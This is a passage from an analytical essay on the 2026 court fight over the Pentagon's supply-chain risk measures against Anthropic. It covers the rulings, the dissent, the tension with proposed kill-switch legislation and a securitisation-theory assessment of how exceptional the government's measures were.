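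Section 3252, the 2010 law at issue before Judge Lin, covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that the law was aimed at covert attacks, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also held that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and denied it a fair hearing. In court, a government lawyer would not say whether officials could lawfully end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president.

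Lin doubted that officials believed their own warning. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible deal and said, "I think we are very close here." By April, the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., dealt with the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it had refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". MeriTalk explained that contractors therefore could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but could use it elsewhere.

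On 25 September, the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the 2018 law covers manipulation of a product by "any person", whatever the motive, so the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said it had no remote kill switch. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not make do with models "trapped in amber". They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

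Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the 2018 law as requiring deliberate subversion, because it appears alongside words such as "sabotage". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

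### When training counts as a threat

Every AI developer uses training to influence what its model will and will not do, and AI safety researchers want developers to get better at it. If, as the majority reasoned, that influence is a supply-chain risk regardless of motive, officials could make the same case against any AI company whose model refuses something they want. They would probably do so only after a quarrel, which is what worried Henderson.

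The ruling is also hard to reconcile with the AI Kill Switch Act, which some members of Congress support and which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Anthropic defended itself by saying it had no such ability over Claude on military networks. The Pentagon could make its argument against Anthropic more strongly against a company that did. Legislators could avoid the conflict by giving the government control of the switch on military systems, but then nobody outside the government could stop a system that officials wanted to keep running.

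### Were these exceptional measures?

Trump and Hegseth clearly made what the Copenhagen School calls a securitising move when they said Anthropic was endangering American lives and national security. Some of their measures departed much further from normal practice than others.

| Measure | How exceptional | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing another AI supplier | Not at all | Lin said the Pentagon was free to do so |
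| Exclusion under the 2018 law | An ordinary law, used in an unusual way | The appeals court upheld it |
| Designation under section 3252 | A law against saboteurs, used on an open critic | Lin set it aside |
| Order to all federal agencies | High, since it covered agencies with no security role | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic | Very high | The government conceded that no statute allowed it; Lin ruled it unlawful |

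"Exceptional measures" therefore describes the ban on contractors' business well, but only partly fits the surviving exclusion. Congress passed the 2018 law in the normal way, and judges reviewed its use. The exceptional step was choosing that law when milder tools were available. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government said ordinary purchasing rules would not have dealt with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, but Lin found no evidence in the record that the government had seriously considered them.

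Securitisation succeeds only if its audience accepts the security claim, and the audience was also divided. Federal agencies began to comply on the day of Trump's order. The appeals court accepted the claim under one law, while Lin rejected it under another. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos by April, so part of the government was not acting as if it believed the claim.

Measures that fail can still do damage. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the full ban took effect. A group of 38 people working on AI told Lin's court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. That would undermine the security that the framing is meant to protect, because officials depend on people inside the companies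 to warn them.

Advocates who describe AI risk as a security problem do not deserve blame for this episode. Both laws are older than their campaign, and Hegseth wanted fewer limits on AI. Using security language did not protect Anthropic either, though its co-founder had told Congress a year earlier that the company wanted to "win the race". But many advocates are asking for similar new powers, such as orders to shut down a model or keep it off the market. The Anthropic case is a reason for any such law to require advance notice, published reasons and quick judicial review, and to define the danger narrowly enough that a minister cannot apply the definition to a critic.

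Congress could also settle the original dispute. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for safeguards in the fiscal 2027 NDAA to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. If legislators set clear limits on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance, the phrase "all lawful uses" would be much less alarming, and the limits would not depend on a supplier's terms of service.
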